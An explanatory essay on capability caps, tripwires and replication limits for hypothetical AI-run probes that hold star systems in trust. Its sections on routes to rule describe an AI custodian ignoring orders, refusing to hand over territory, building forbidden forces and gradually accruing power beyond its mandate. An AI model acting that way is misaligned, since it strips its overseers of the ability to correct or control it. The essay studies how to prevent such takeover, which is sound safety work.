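# Capability caps and tripwires for AI-run space probes that hold territory in trust

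## Why send a custodian, and how it could become a ruler

Capability caps and tripwires are limits that designers could build into a *custodian*, an AI-run space probe, or the station it builds, that holds a star system in trust for others without owning it. The idea is speculative and concerns the far future. The probe would travel to a distant star, build a station, and keep others from taking over the system until people had decided who should own it. Light takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun, so anyone sending orders from home would be acting on news more than four years old, and the orders would take just as long to arrive. A machine powerful enough to guard a star system despite these delays may also be powerful enough to rule it.

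A custodian holds territory for its *beneficiaries*, the people or institutions who may later decide how it is used. Some of them may not exist yet at launch. The *mandate* is the written list of what the custodian must, may and may not do. A *capability cap* is a fixed upper limit on something the custodian can have or do, such as copies, power supply or weapons. A *tripwire* is a measurable condition that triggers a set response without a fresh decision by the custodian. A crude tripwire would halt all construction once power output passed a stated figure. Caps and tripwires are meant to keep the custodian from becoming a *de facto sovereign*, an agent that in practice decides what happens in a territory and that nobody else can overrule, whatever its legal title.

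An agent in space could easily control territory without holding title to it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from appropriating any celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty or by occupying it. According to Zitelmann's *The space economy will not succeed without private ownership*, lawyers disagree about whether the ban also covers private owners. A custodian that claimed nothing could keep to the letter of the treaty and still be the only agent with the power to decide what happens in its system.

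Hardly anyone has written specifically about custodial probes. The closest published proposal is *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a short article from the research group Forethought about an AI that would police inhabited colonies rather than keep an empty star system for later. Much of the rest is blog posts and forum threads. Designers therefore have to draw analogies from work on self-replicating machines, spacecraft, AI systems that accept correction, and territories that states have held in trust on Earth, and some of these analogies fit badly.

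### The machine

A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that can copy itself, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out a theory of self-reproducing machines. According to the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), a probe would reach a star, use what it finds there to build more probes and their fuel or launch equipment, and send them on to the next stars and eventually to other galaxies. Each probe would have to carry an AI, because the work is too complicated for anyone at home to guide from so far away.

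Sources disagree about how close anyone is to building a self-replicating probe. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) puts the von Neumann probe far beyond present ability. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* argues that they are close, and describes how a machine might build an interstellar craft out of asteroid material, including 3D-printed circuitry for its neural networks. Nobody has yet made a machine that can do all of this.

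A custodian has to build, but it need not copy itself without end, and perhaps need not copy itself at all. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) separates "Explorer" probes, which have a specific mission and tightly specified goals, from "Philosopher" probes, whose AI is advanced enough to construct infrastructure on arrival. Its example of a Philosopher is the probe in Stephen Baxter's story "Star Call", which brakes at Alpha Centauri with its own fusion engine and then builds a power station from local resources. Later ships use the station's beam to slow down, so they need no braking engines and can carry far more cargo. A custodian has the Explorer's narrow task but needs much of the Philosopher's equipment.

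### The case for securing systems early

The case for sending a custodian rests mostly on fear of a race. Forethought argues that if anyone may keep whatever they can reach and defend, people have a reason to sacrifice almost anything to get there first, including the resources of whole stars, which they would use to push probes closer to the speed of light. Forethought acknowledges that nobody knows how large this waste would be. In the worst case, it could consume much of the resources they were competing for. The race would also favour whoever cares most about acquiring things.

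The same worry applies within the solar system. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that a country or company could grab unowned resources there and so turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting one. Jordan Stone, who works on space and AI, also expects that one actor could outgrow the rest of the world by taking space resources, and thinks conditions in space might favour the first mover. One commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argued that a one-year delay in starting self-replicating industry would be decisive, so no faction with the technology would accept the delay. Governments already talk about space as a race. Dinner (2026), in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, reports a US declaration that "the nation that leads in space will shape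 the future of humanity", though it came with no new money or programmes.

Custody seems to offer a way out of the race. If a neutral machine already holds a star system, nobody gains by rushing there, and people can take their time deciding who should have it. This is an inference from the race argument, and it depends on rivals believing that the machine is neutral. A country that did not help write the mandate may see someone else's custodian as a claim to the star it is heading for.

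The other argument for haste is that the expansion of space is speeding up, carrying distant galaxies beyond the reach of anything sent from here. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region still within reach the affectable universe. It has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years and contains some 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year every year, putting roughly three more galaxies out of reach.

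### The case for waiting

The yearly loss is about one part in 5 billion of the whole. Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers "Not really."

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

Delaying launch by a year is worthwhile if it raises the speed of the spacecraft, the chance of surviving to launch day, or the quality of what people eventually do in space by even one part in 5 billion. The percentages barely change for slower craft, down to about 2% of the speed of light. But they depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on it.

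The cosmological argument does not apply within the Local Group. Gravity holds the Milky Way together and binds it to the group's 54 other galaxies, so the expansion of the universe will not carry any of their stars out of reach. The case for sending custodians to stars in our own galaxy therefore has to rest on the race alone.

One objection to the race argument is that a faster probe can leave later and still arrive first. For example, the Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a probe travelling at 50% of the speed of light would take 5 million years to get there, ignoring the expansion of space. A probe travelling at 51% could leave 98,000 years later and still get there first. On this view, a rushed launch secures very little, because anyone who spends the intervening time building better engines will overtake it.

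That example depends mostly on distance, though. For a star ten light years away, the same gain in speed makes up for a head start of less than five months, and even a beam of light could make up only ten years. The advantage of waiting also shrinks as probes approach the speed of light. If the early probe already travels at 99.9% of that speed, nothing that leaves more than about 2,500 years later can beat it to Andromeda. And whichever probe arrives first may have multiplied by the time the second one gets there. So the prospect of being overtaken is a good reason not to hurry towards other galaxies with poor engines. It offers little reassurance about nearby stars, or if engineers reach the top speed long before anyone has settled what the territory is for. That order of events seems quite likely, because deciding who should own a galaxy isn't an engineering problem like building a very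 fast probe.

Another way to avoid the race is to stop anyone from leaving. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes an artificial superintelligence that enforces a treaty between the United States and China. It could presumably block early launches too, and then nobody would need to send a custodian.

The case for early custody is therefore narrow. Expansion gives almost no reason to hurry, and the race gives a real one mainly for nearby systems and mainly if governments cannot agree to hold back. A treaty strong enough to appoint a trusted custodian might be strong enough to forbid launches instead, which would be cheaper and easier to undo. The remaining reason for custody is insurance against cheating or the treaty's failure.

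### How long custody might last

If people do send custodians, the job could last a very long time. *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Its supplements include a Space Governance Plan, filed under "Speculative Analysis", which reportedly suggests releasing space resources in stages: 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on. Unlike a single distribution, this would let people correct a mistake in one round before the next.

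If each interval in the schedule is ten times the one before, half of the resources would be distributed after 100,000 years, 90% after a billion, and the last tenth after ten billion. By then, about 80% of the galaxies now within reach would no longer be reachable, unless something had already set out for them. This is only an illustration, since the schedule's "and so on" could mean many things. The proposal does not depend on AI-run probes being the custodians, but somebody has to keep whatever remains undistributed. Even the early steps require a custodian to stay faithful for a thousand years to beneficiaries whose institutions may not resemble any its designers knew.

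### Three routes to rule

No published work appears to classify the ways a custodian could end up governing the territory it was sent to hold. Three of these ways seem worth separating because they call for different precautions.

The most obvious way for a custodian to become a ruler is to seize power deliberately. Its aims could differ from its mandate at launch or drift from it later, and it could act on them by ignoring an order, refusing to give up the territory, or building forces it was never supposed to have. If the present race between AI companies continues, the AI Futures Project does not expect humans to keep effective control of their AIs once these become superintelligent. The bad intention could also come from people. The AI Futures Project warns that well-behaved AIs could leave a tiny group of people in effective control of everything, and such a group could write its own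 interests into a custodian before launch. Beneficiaries who arrived centuries later would find a custodian loyal to that group rather than to them.

A custodian's power can grow gradually without any bad intention. Suppose its mandate is to keep unauthorised ships out. It detects something it cannot identify, so it builds a bigger telescope. The telescope needs power, the power plant needs spare parts, the spare parts need a mine and a factory, and a factory on the far side of the system needs a local AI to run it. Each step sensibly solves the last problem, and a human supervisor might have approved every one. After a few centuries the custodian runs the only economy in the system. The decisive step can look innocent. The power station in Baxter's story is a gift to later travellers, but whoever controls its beam also decides which ships can stop.

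The third route is default, in which the custodian can become a ruler while keeping every rule it has. It guards the system, declines to settle it, and waits for someone with the authority to take over, but nobody comes. The civilisation that sent it may have died out, lost interest, or broken into factions that each claim to be the rightful heir. Ord raises the subtler possibility that a civilisation's values drift so far over long periods that one might say another civilisation had replaced it. The custodian then has to decide whether any visitors are its beneficiaries, and an agent that decides who counts as the owner already holds much of an owner's power.

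Distance makes a custodian more likely to default. A footnote to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* credits Kevin Kohler with the observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, and adds that nobody knows how quickly cohesion fails beyond that. The analogy is limited, since colonial governors were people with careers and families at home, but a message to the nearest star would take about seventeen times as long. Ord calculates that a craft that travels more than half the radius of the affectable universe can never return, and that no signal it sends from there can reach home. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, about seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies lie beyond that point, and nobody on Earth could ever learn whether a custodian in one of them had kept its word.

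### The custodian that cannot hold anything

A feeble probe, such as a beacon that only announces a claim, would avoid all this, but the first serious rival would ignore it. Forethought argues that sending its proposed guardians after the settlers would be imprudent, because a rogue system might outrun or overpower a guardian that came too late. In Forethought's view, slow probes and probes that cannot copy themselves pose no such danger. A custodian may therefore not need to match every conceivable visitor, but it does need to seriously obstruct the kind that could win a race.

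An easy off switch creates the same weakness in a less visible form. If a short coded message can switch off the custodian, whoever steals the code or forges the message can take the territory, and beneficiaries who are light years away will hear about the theft years after it happens. The thief might also gain a working station with power, mines and spare parts, and so start from a stronger position than if nobody had sent a custodian.

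## Writing the mandate: how much power the task needs

A designer could write the mandate by listing the custodian's duties, working out the least power each one needs, and granting no more than that. The entries below are inferences from the task rather than engineering estimates.

| Duty | Least power it needs | How the need could grow |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the system | Telescopes, a modest power supply, spare parts | Small or dark objects take larger telescopes to find |
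| Report home | A transmitter | A more distant star takes a stronger signal |
| Preserve the territory | Almost none, since an empty system keeps itself | The custodian starts to "protect" planets from natural change |
| Keep rivals from seizing it | Some way to obstruct a newcomer | Stronger rivals take more force to stop |

A probe needs very little capability to watch, report and preserve. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper on why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations, describes a small probe with archives, genomes, instruments and the capacity to repair itself. It calls this "a backup and an observatory" and contrasts it with a galactic empire. Even without the genomes, such a probe would have most of what a custodian needs. Only the duty to keep rivals out requires more, and nobody can say how much more, because that depends on what the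 rivals are capable of.

The duties also conflict. Whatever the custodian mines to defend the system will no longer be there for the beneficiaries when they arrive. All four duties also depend on the station staying in working order for centuries, and that upkeep could start to turn a modest station into an economy. A mandate could guard against this by tying each piece of equipment to a duty and a quantity. For instance, it might allow a mine only to make spare parts for the listed telescopes, up to a stated tonnage per century.

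### Permitted acts or forbidden acts

A mandate can list what the custodian may do and forbid everything else, or list what it may not do and allow everything else. The difference matters most when something happens that nobody foresaw, because only the second kind of mandate lets the custodian respond in a way the list doesn't mention.

Any list of forbidden acts will probably have gaps. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Jordan Stone lists events that could destroy a galaxy-wide civilisation, and guesses that the list covers less than half of the real ones. Stone compares the task to asking an ancient Roman how artificial intelligence might bring down a modern society. Anyone drawing up prohibitions for a superintelligent custodian would face the same difficulty, and the custodian would have centuries to find what they had missed.

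*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) offers a partial model for a list of permitted acts. It concerns AI agents on Earth, which can copy themselves too quickly for anyone to rule on each copy, so people would write the rules for copying in advance. An agent has to register every copy it makes. Its "legal interlock", a component that relays its regulated dealings, blocks any dealings for an unregistered copy. Copies also get their computing power, money and data through regulated dealings, and value ceilings limit how much the parent can spend on them. Some limits apply to a whole group of agents as well as to each member, so an agent can't get around them by copying itself.

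A custodian's designers would write rules in advance for a similar reason, although their problem is slow messages rather than fast copying. A limit on the whole group would suit a custodian too, because a cap on power per station does little if the custodian can build more stations. Refusing to deal with unregistered copies would work poorly. On Earth, that refusal keeps computers and money from an unregistered copy because somebody else owns them. A custodian can mine what it needs, so a rule against unregistered copies would bind it only if its designers had built the rule into the machinery.

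A list of permitted acts can leave out something the custodian needs to do. If it doesn't permit action to stop a comet from hitting the station, the beneficiaries could lose their custodian. In an empty system that loss is usually bearable, because the planets are still there. It is less bearable if a rival has read the list and arrives by a method it doesn't cover. Loose wording is another risk, since a custodian could stretch "maintain the station" to cover a mine, a factory and eventually a whole industry. On balance, a list of permitted acts suits an empty system better, with broad permission to observe and report, narrow permission to build or use force, and numerical limits. A few outright bans, such as one on sending copies to other stars, could then guard against permissions that turn out to be broader than intended.

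### The nightwatchman proposal

Forethought's nightwatchman, the closest published design, would work mainly from a list of forbidden acts. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends the country. The AI 2040 supplement on space governance mentions the nightwatchman idea briefly, and Forethought's August 2026 article develops it.

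The problem it addresses is "galactic anarchy", a future in which every group of settlers governs itself. Even if most of them harmed no one outside, a single rogue system could start a wasteful race for resources, create suffering on an astronomical scale, or perhaps set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of altered physics expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it meets. Punishment afterwards would not work, because neighbours might not learn for millions of years that an aggressor had conquered a galaxy, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than put resources into a distant war. Forethought concludes that the enforcer must be in place before anything happens.

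Every probe leaving the solar system would therefore carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman. Launches might have to wait until people had settled the nightwatchman's rules. They might also have to wait until technology had advanced almost as far as it can, so that people knew which dangers the nightwatchman had to prevent. At the destination, it would keep a "decisive strategic advantage" over the colony, meaning enough power to defeat anyone there. To keep that advantage, it might monitor industrial growth and the creation of other superintelligent AIs, and ensure that each new AI either shared its aims or could not interfere.

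Every probe leaving the colony would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman and obey the rules against racing. Within the colony, the nightwatchman would stop prohibited activities, so it or a trusted delegate would probably have to audit how people used computing power and other resources. Settlers could also ask it to enforce contracts with people in other star systems, who would otherwise learn of a broken promise too late. Forethought adds that it might also collect taxes for public goods.

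The rules could change after launch through updates from "legitimate authorities", such as a new prohibition that everyone had voted for or a warning about a newly discovered way to destroy the universe. Forethought doesn't expect many such warnings, because people will probably have done most of the relevant science before they leave. It doesn't specify who would vote or how. It also notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually cut distant settlements off from all messages. The nightwatchmen could then switch themselves off, since a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to the others.

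### The authors' own objections

The most serious drawback Forethought acknowledges is that its proposal involves some lock-in. A code that is too broad or too hard to update could close off moral and social progress, but rogue actors will get around or rewrite one that is too thin or too easy to update. Forethought argues that its version may be close to the least lock-in that would still avoid catastrophe, since the alternatives include a single AI that makes every important decision.

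Surveillance would have to be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial facility in every star system. Forethought accepts that some people would value the future less as a result, but argues that enforcement can stay narrow, with lax monitoring for offenses like unpaid taxes and strict monitoring for vacuum decay. If the nightwatchmen were identical, they would also share any bug, but varying their designs would raise the odds that at least one is flawed.

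Forethought wants nightwatchmen to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, is far below one. It writes of billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each. Even one billion galaxies with one million systems each would require 10<sup>15</sup> nightwatchmen, at one per system, so the chance that any particular one ever fails would have to be far below one in a quadrillion. Forethought admits that nobody can reach such reliability today. It hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, may one day achieve it. Such a proof would not show that the specification was what people wanted.

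Forethought would trust no present government with this power, and says it would probably oppose the whole scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Stone arrives at a similar design by considering the danger of galaxy-wide catastrophe, and is also uneasy about it. Stone's governance system would have to travel ahead of settlers or with them, and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would need to know every route to such a catastrophe, observe any activity that might lead to one, and have the power to stop it. It would also have to find emerging alien civilisations and bring them into the system. Stone says that part of this list "basically describe[s] God" and that the system has "very authoritarian vibes".

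### An empty system needs less

Most of the nightwatchman's powers exist because of the colonists. In an empty system, the only industry to monitor is the custodian's own, and there are no contracts to enforce or taxes to collect. If the custodian launches no probes, it needs no rule about what they must carry. It still needs the channel for policy updates and some advantage over intruders.

That advantage can be much smaller than a nightwatchman's, because a custodian has to stop a newcomer that arrives with only what it could carry between the stars, while a nightwatchman has to stay ahead of a growing economy for as long as the colony lasts. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, the engineer Robert Freitas (1980) sketched a starship that delivers a "seed" factory of about 443 tonnes, which then builds everything else from local material. A NASA team in *1982 Self Replicating Lunar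 Factory* (1982) assumed a seed of 100 tons for the Moon. If a rival brings something similar, the custodian needs only enough power to deal with a few hundred tonnes of machinery, provided that it acts before the machinery multiplies.

The earlier the custodian spots an intruder, the less force it needs, so good telescopes can replace some weapons. Telescopes are also much less useful than weapons for ruling people. The argument is weaker if a rival sends a thousand seeds at once, or if a superintelligent rival can do a great deal with a few hundred tonnes.

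A small custodian would still need a workshop, but not necessarily one that can make another custodian. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* points out that a civilisation that bans open-ended replication can still allow bounded replication, non-replicating probes, or local manufacturing under strict constraints.

### When people settle there

Once settlers arrive, they will build industry and AIs of their own and may want to launch probes. If the mandate still requires the custodian to prevent anyone from seizing the system, every ambitious settler is a potential rival, and the custodian has a reason to inspect factories, restrict launches and stay stronger than everyone else. It might also own the only working mines and power plants for light years around, and with that head start it could become a nightwatchman without anyone having decided to appoint one.

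The mandate should therefore state how the custodian's powers change when settlers arrive, and the safest default is for those powers to shrink. The drawback is that nobody would then stop the settlers from joining a race for other stars. If people want a machine to prevent that, the settlers could bring a separate one, under rules they had accepted before leaving. Two powerful machines in one system might come into conflict or collude. Even so, separate machines seem better than letting a custodian sent to guard an empty system end up policing the people who settle there, because the settlers could at least refuse the second machine before they set out.

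A reader replying to Forethought on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested increasing people's resources about tenfold at a time before anyone leaves the solar system, pausing after each step to study what went wrong. Designers could raise a custodian's limits the same way, starting small and increasing each limit only after a trial at the previous one. Most of those trials would have to take place near home, where people could check the results and intervene.

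### The minimum capability of concern

Forethought regards probes as harmless if they are slow or cannot copy themselves. The nightwatchman therefore only has to be in place by the time anyone launches a probe that could win a race for space if it started one, or that could trigger a catastrophe across the galaxy. Forethought calls this threshold the minimum capability of concern and says nobody knows where it lies.

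Some old NASA figures show why replication matters so much. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, enough to generate 500 gigawatts. A 100-ton payload that could not copy itself would take 6,000 years to do this, making about 170 tons of cells a year. Over the nine years or so it takes to exchange messages with the nearest stars, it would add roughly 700 megawatts, the output of one large power station. At the other extreme, *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) recounts an argument that unchecked replicators would consume the galaxy within 150 generations, or about a million years, by which point there would be some 10<sup>47</sup> of them and they would start to cannibalise each other.

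A probe that can replicate would still do so slowly, though. Freitas estimated about 1,000 years per generation, assuming technology about ten times better than that of 1980. *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration* divides this into 500 years for the probe to build a factory complex and 500 years for the factory to make each copy. Faster ships could also overtake the early ones, and Stone expects that an expedition that caught up with the first settlers could probably bring them into a common system of government. Some settlers might refuse if star systems are easy to defend.

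The same threshold applies to the custodian. If it cannot launch fast, self-copying probes, it may misrule one star system but cannot spread to others, and people elsewhere have time to respond. A designer can therefore limit its telescopes less strictly than its launchers. But the custodian still has to defend its territory against rivals above the threshold, which is plausible only if defence is easier than attack. Forethought's argument relies on that assumption. Stone disagrees with it, and reports being in the minority.

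### Why the limits must act locally

Suppose a custodian 4.3 light years away, about as far as Alpha Centauri, begins to build more than it should, and its industry doubles every year. The news takes 4.3 years to reach home, and the order to stop takes another 4.3 years to arrive. In those 8.6 years the industry grows by a factor of 2<sup>8.6</sup>, or about 390. Any force that people at home thought sufficient to back up the order would face an opponent about 390 times as large as the one they had heard about.

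At 100 light years, the delay is 200 years and the formula gives 200 doublings, which is physically absurd. About 60 doublings would take Freitas's 443-tonne seed factory to the mass of Mercury. Growth would run short of energy, scarce elements or planets long before the order arrived. If the factory did reach that mass, it would do so about 40 years before anyone at home learned that it had started growing.

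Yearly doubling is a fast assumed rate, and the result depends heavily on it. The economy in the published AI 2040 scenario also grows by about 100% a year by 2035, according to the Japanese trade outlet ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. But that scenario concerns Earth, which already has mines, factories and suppliers, and a lone station might grow far more slowly.

| Time for industry to double | Growth during 8.6 years (4.3 light years away) | Growth during 200 years (100 light years away) |
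|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 390-fold | resources run out first |
| 10 years | 1.8-fold | about a million-fold |
| 100 years | 6% | 4-fold |
| 1,000 years | 0.6% | 15% |

Empires offer a rough check because they ruled by what The Space Review calls "dispatch and delay", and a command could arrive after the facts had changed. The three-month limit that Kevin Kohler observed comes from cases such as the nineteenth-century voyage from England to Australia, so a question and its answer took six months. Even a colony that doubled its economy every year, which no real colony did, would have grown by only 41% in that time, too little for its governor to outgrow the empire before a reply arrived.

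If growth between letters is what matters, the three-month boundary depends on the growth rate. To keep growth during an exchange of messages to the same 41%, industry 4.3 light years away would have to take at least 17 years to double, and industry 100 light years away at least 400. The analogy is loose, but it suggests that a designer who slows a custodian's growth enough can leave some decisions to people at home. Slow growth doesn't help with acts that take only a day, such as launching a copy or firing on a ship. Limits on those acts have to work without waiting for an order.

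## Limiting how many copies the custodian can make

Copying is the power that most needs a cap, because every copy can make more copies. Designers can limit it by leaving out something that copying requires, such as machinery, parts or plans. They can also leave everything in place and add a rule or a counter. A missing part is usually harder for a custodian to get around than a rule.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if its design keeps it from evolving and from competing with living things for resources. They also rely on withholding something the replicator needs, mainly by physically separating it from its instructions or some of its parts. They would ban any replicator that is not inherently safe. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation separate from Forethought,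 included a similar principle in its 2000 guidelines, that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment".

The guidelines concern molecular machines on Earth, where a runaway replicator could damage the living world. An empty star system may have no life to damage, but it is still a natural, uncontrolled environment. A custodian that copied itself from local rock would therefore break the principle against replication in such environments, and its designers would need a good reason for an exception.

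Whoever sets the cap would also have to define a copy. *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes, and its implications for the Fermi paradox* (Barlow, 2012) describes a self-replicating probe as a collection of machines. Robots explore the system and gather material, a "slow assembler" turns the material into components, and a large factory can use the components to make more robots and slow assemblers. A custodian with this equipment could build a second assembler and a second factory without making a complete replica of itself, so a cap on slow assemblers would be harder to evade than a cap on copies.

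### No copying at all

Preventing a custodian from copying itself keeps it from spreading, but it must still be able to repair itself. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, points out that engineers have almost no experience with machines older than about 50 years. The Voyager spacecraft have lasted that long with the help of backup systems and by switching instruments off. A custodian may have to work for a thousand years or more, so it needs a workshop to replace its parts. If the workshop can replace every part, it can also make all the parts for a second custodian.

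*Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) notes that probes which need a great deal of self-repair may not be far from self-replication. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) describes a concept that deliberately combines the two, in which the module that makes copies could also repair the probe's power supply, propulsion and controls.

A ban on copying is only as strong as the limits on what the workshop can make. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, distinguishes a factory that can make many copies of a product from one that can make another factory. The first kind can consist of specialised machines that do nothing on their own. A custodian's workshop could be of the first kind, able to make pipes, mirrors and brackets but no machine tools. This limit might not last, because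 a patient AI could use simple tools to make more complex ones, as Jacobstein observes that people do.

In *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, Sitaker (2016) suggests another kind of gap. If one type of robot can build only a second type, and the second can build only the first, their numbers cannot grow exponentially unless both construction programs and all the materials are available at once. A custodian that carried only one of the programs could build any number of workers, but the workers could not build another custodian. This assumes the custodian could not write the other program itself.

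Designers could also leave out much of the workshop by sending several custodians to the same star. If each had a 70% chance of lasting long enough, and their failures were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of three survived. But identical machines might well fail for the same reason, so the real figure would be lower.

### Copying only at chosen sites

If people want custodians in a great many systems, launching every one from home may be impractical. People could instead let only some sites make copies. Barlow's scheme for exploring the galaxy works roughly this way, although its purpose is science rather than custody.

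Barlow's probes travel at 1% of the speed of light and hop up to 100 light years at a time. On arrival, a probe spends about 1,000 years building its factory before it sends out more probes. Barlow divides the destinations into "branch nodes", which send probes onward, and "end nodes", which do not. An end node still builds the full factory, so it is able to send out probes. If a custodian were limited this way, only a rule in its plan would keep it from making more copies.

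Barlow proposes a stronger limit later in the same paper. Once probes have explored the first million or so systems, each branch node would send out only about ten full probes. It would explore the other stars in its area with reduced probes, which carry the robots but no slow assembler, so they cannot copy themselves. These probes eventually run out of fuel and go dead. If one found something interesting, the branch node could send a full probe after it. Barlow estimates that this would cut the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000.

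If one site sends out ten full probes, each of those founds a site that sends out ten more, and so on for five levels, the total is 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 replicating sites. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) estimates that exploring the whole galaxy would take about one replication per star, or roughly 100 billion. With 111,111 sites, each would serve about 900,000 stars using probes that cannot copy themselves.

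The calculation shows only how the numbers grow, and Barlow's hops are much too short to cover the galaxy in five steps. Five hops of 100 light years reach 500 light years from the start, a region with about 2 million stars if stars are as dense there as in Barlow's figure for the Sun's neighbourhood. Covering the 50,000 light years from the galaxy's centre to its edge in five hops would require hops of 10,000 light years, each taking a million years at Barlow's speed. Each site's 900,000 stars would fill a region about 400 light years in radius, so the most distant non-copying probes would travel for about 40,000 years.

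A custodian without a slow assembler would also be hard to keep running. Barlow's reduced probes can go dead once they have reported what they found, but a custodian has to keep working to hold its territory. The branch site would have to send replacements, which would make every custodian in the region dependent on it. Having fewer copying sites leaves less to inspect, but each site matters more, because a branch site that served 900,000 systems would be a much better base for an empire than a custodian at a single star.

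### Parts the custodian cannot make

A *vitamin part* is a component that a replicator needs but cannot make, so the stock on board limits how many copies it can make. RepRap, a project to build 3D printers that can print many of their own parts, uses the term for items such as steel rods, which users must get elsewhere. Biologists have used the same principle as a safety measure. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a therapeutic gut bacterium without the gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. It lives in the gut, where thymidine is available, and dies within 72 hours outside it.

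The engineer Alex Ellery, who works on self-replicating machines for the Moon, has proposed controlling them through their supplies. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben describe two "kill switches", either of which would stop further copying if withheld. The first is ordinary salt, which is scarce on the Moon and would have to come from Earth. Without it, the machines could not make some of their magnets, glass and plastics. The second is a group of metals, including tungsten and cobalt, that would come from a central mine near the lunar south pole.

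Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, concluded that switches of this kind would not work for an interstellar probe, presumably because it receives no shipments that anyone could stop. That objection doesn't apply to a finite stock loaded before launch, because nobody has to cut off the supply later. A finite stock also limits the total number of copies rather than the rate of copying. A custodian with ten sets of vitamin parts can have at most ten descendants, whether it builds all ten itself or each one builds the next.

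Choosing the part is harder at another star, however. Salt and tungsten would not work as vitamins there, because the custodian can probably find both. Ellery and Eiben concede that the salt switch would not work even on Mars. An interstellar vitamin has to be a part that is hard to make even when its raw materials are available.

Marinko, who has spent a career in metallurgy and industrial engineering, gives reasons to think that a probe would struggle to make many of its own parts. NASA's classic study assumed that a replicating factory could make 90% to 96% of its own components and would get the rest from home. According to Marinko, the rest are the hardest to make: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. Nearly all electrical insulation on Earth is a plastic that depends on the petrochemical industry, and a modern chip factory uses tens of thousands of specialised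 inputs. Even smelting metal is difficult, because a furnace needs a heat-resistant lining and making the lining takes a furnace. In a follow-up, Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), Marinko considers making parts from metal powder without melting it, and finds that this needs lined furnaces too.

Marinko's essay is about whether self-replicating probes are possible, not how to restrain them. If Marinko is right, designers of early custodians would not have to invent a vitamin, because the probes could not make their own processors, whatever their mandate. One reader of the essay suggested that delicate electronics might limit the number of copies. Other readers thought the obstacles were smaller, because some asteroids contain a few percent organic material and a more advanced civilisation might build things atom by atom. Those objections matter more for a custodian than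 for an ordinary probe, since a superintelligent AI might have centuries to learn how to make chips. A vitamin may therefore delay copying for a long time but not prevent it permanently.

The most awkward problem is that spare parts and vitamin parts are often the same. If a custodian uses up one set of electronics every 200 years, a designer who wants it to last 2,400 years would pack 12 sets, which would be enough for 12 copies on the day it arrived. One solution is a part that the custodian needs for making a copy but rarely for repairs. For example, in Freitas and Merkle's design for a molecular assembler, the machine must import 30 atoms each of silicon and tin for tool tips to build a daughter machine, but it needs neither element to make ordinary products of carbon and hydrogen. The equivalent in a custodian might be a sealed controller that a slow assembler needs in order to start.

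Vitamin parts also work poorly in a large network because the first probe has to carry enough for all its descendants. If NASA's 90% to 96% is a share of mass, a 100-ton probe needs 4 to 10 tons of imported parts for each copy, so the network of 111,111 sites would require at least 444,000 tons at the start. Even if the only vitamin were a one-kilogram controller, the first probe would have to carry 111 tons of them. People at home could instead send new parts to each site and regain the ability to cut off the supply, but at Barlow's speed a delivery over 100 light years takes 10,000 years.

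### Copying only on instruction

Designers can also keep the blueprint out of the machines that do the building, as in Merkle's *broadcast architecture*. A central computer stores the program and sends out one instruction at a time, which the builders carry out as it arrives. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* contrasts this with living cells and NASA's designs for lunar factories, all of which carry a full set of plans. One computer can direct a great many simple builders. They stop working when it stops transmitting, and a builder that gets separated is useless by itself.

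Distance makes it awkward to broadcast building instructions to a custodian. If the central computer is on Earth and the builders are 4.3 light years away, any instruction that depends on the result of the last one arrives 8.6 years after it. Sending the whole program at once avoids the wait, but then the custodian can record it and keep it as a blueprint. Sitaker notes that one reason for broadcasting was to save memory in very small machines, and memory is now cheap.

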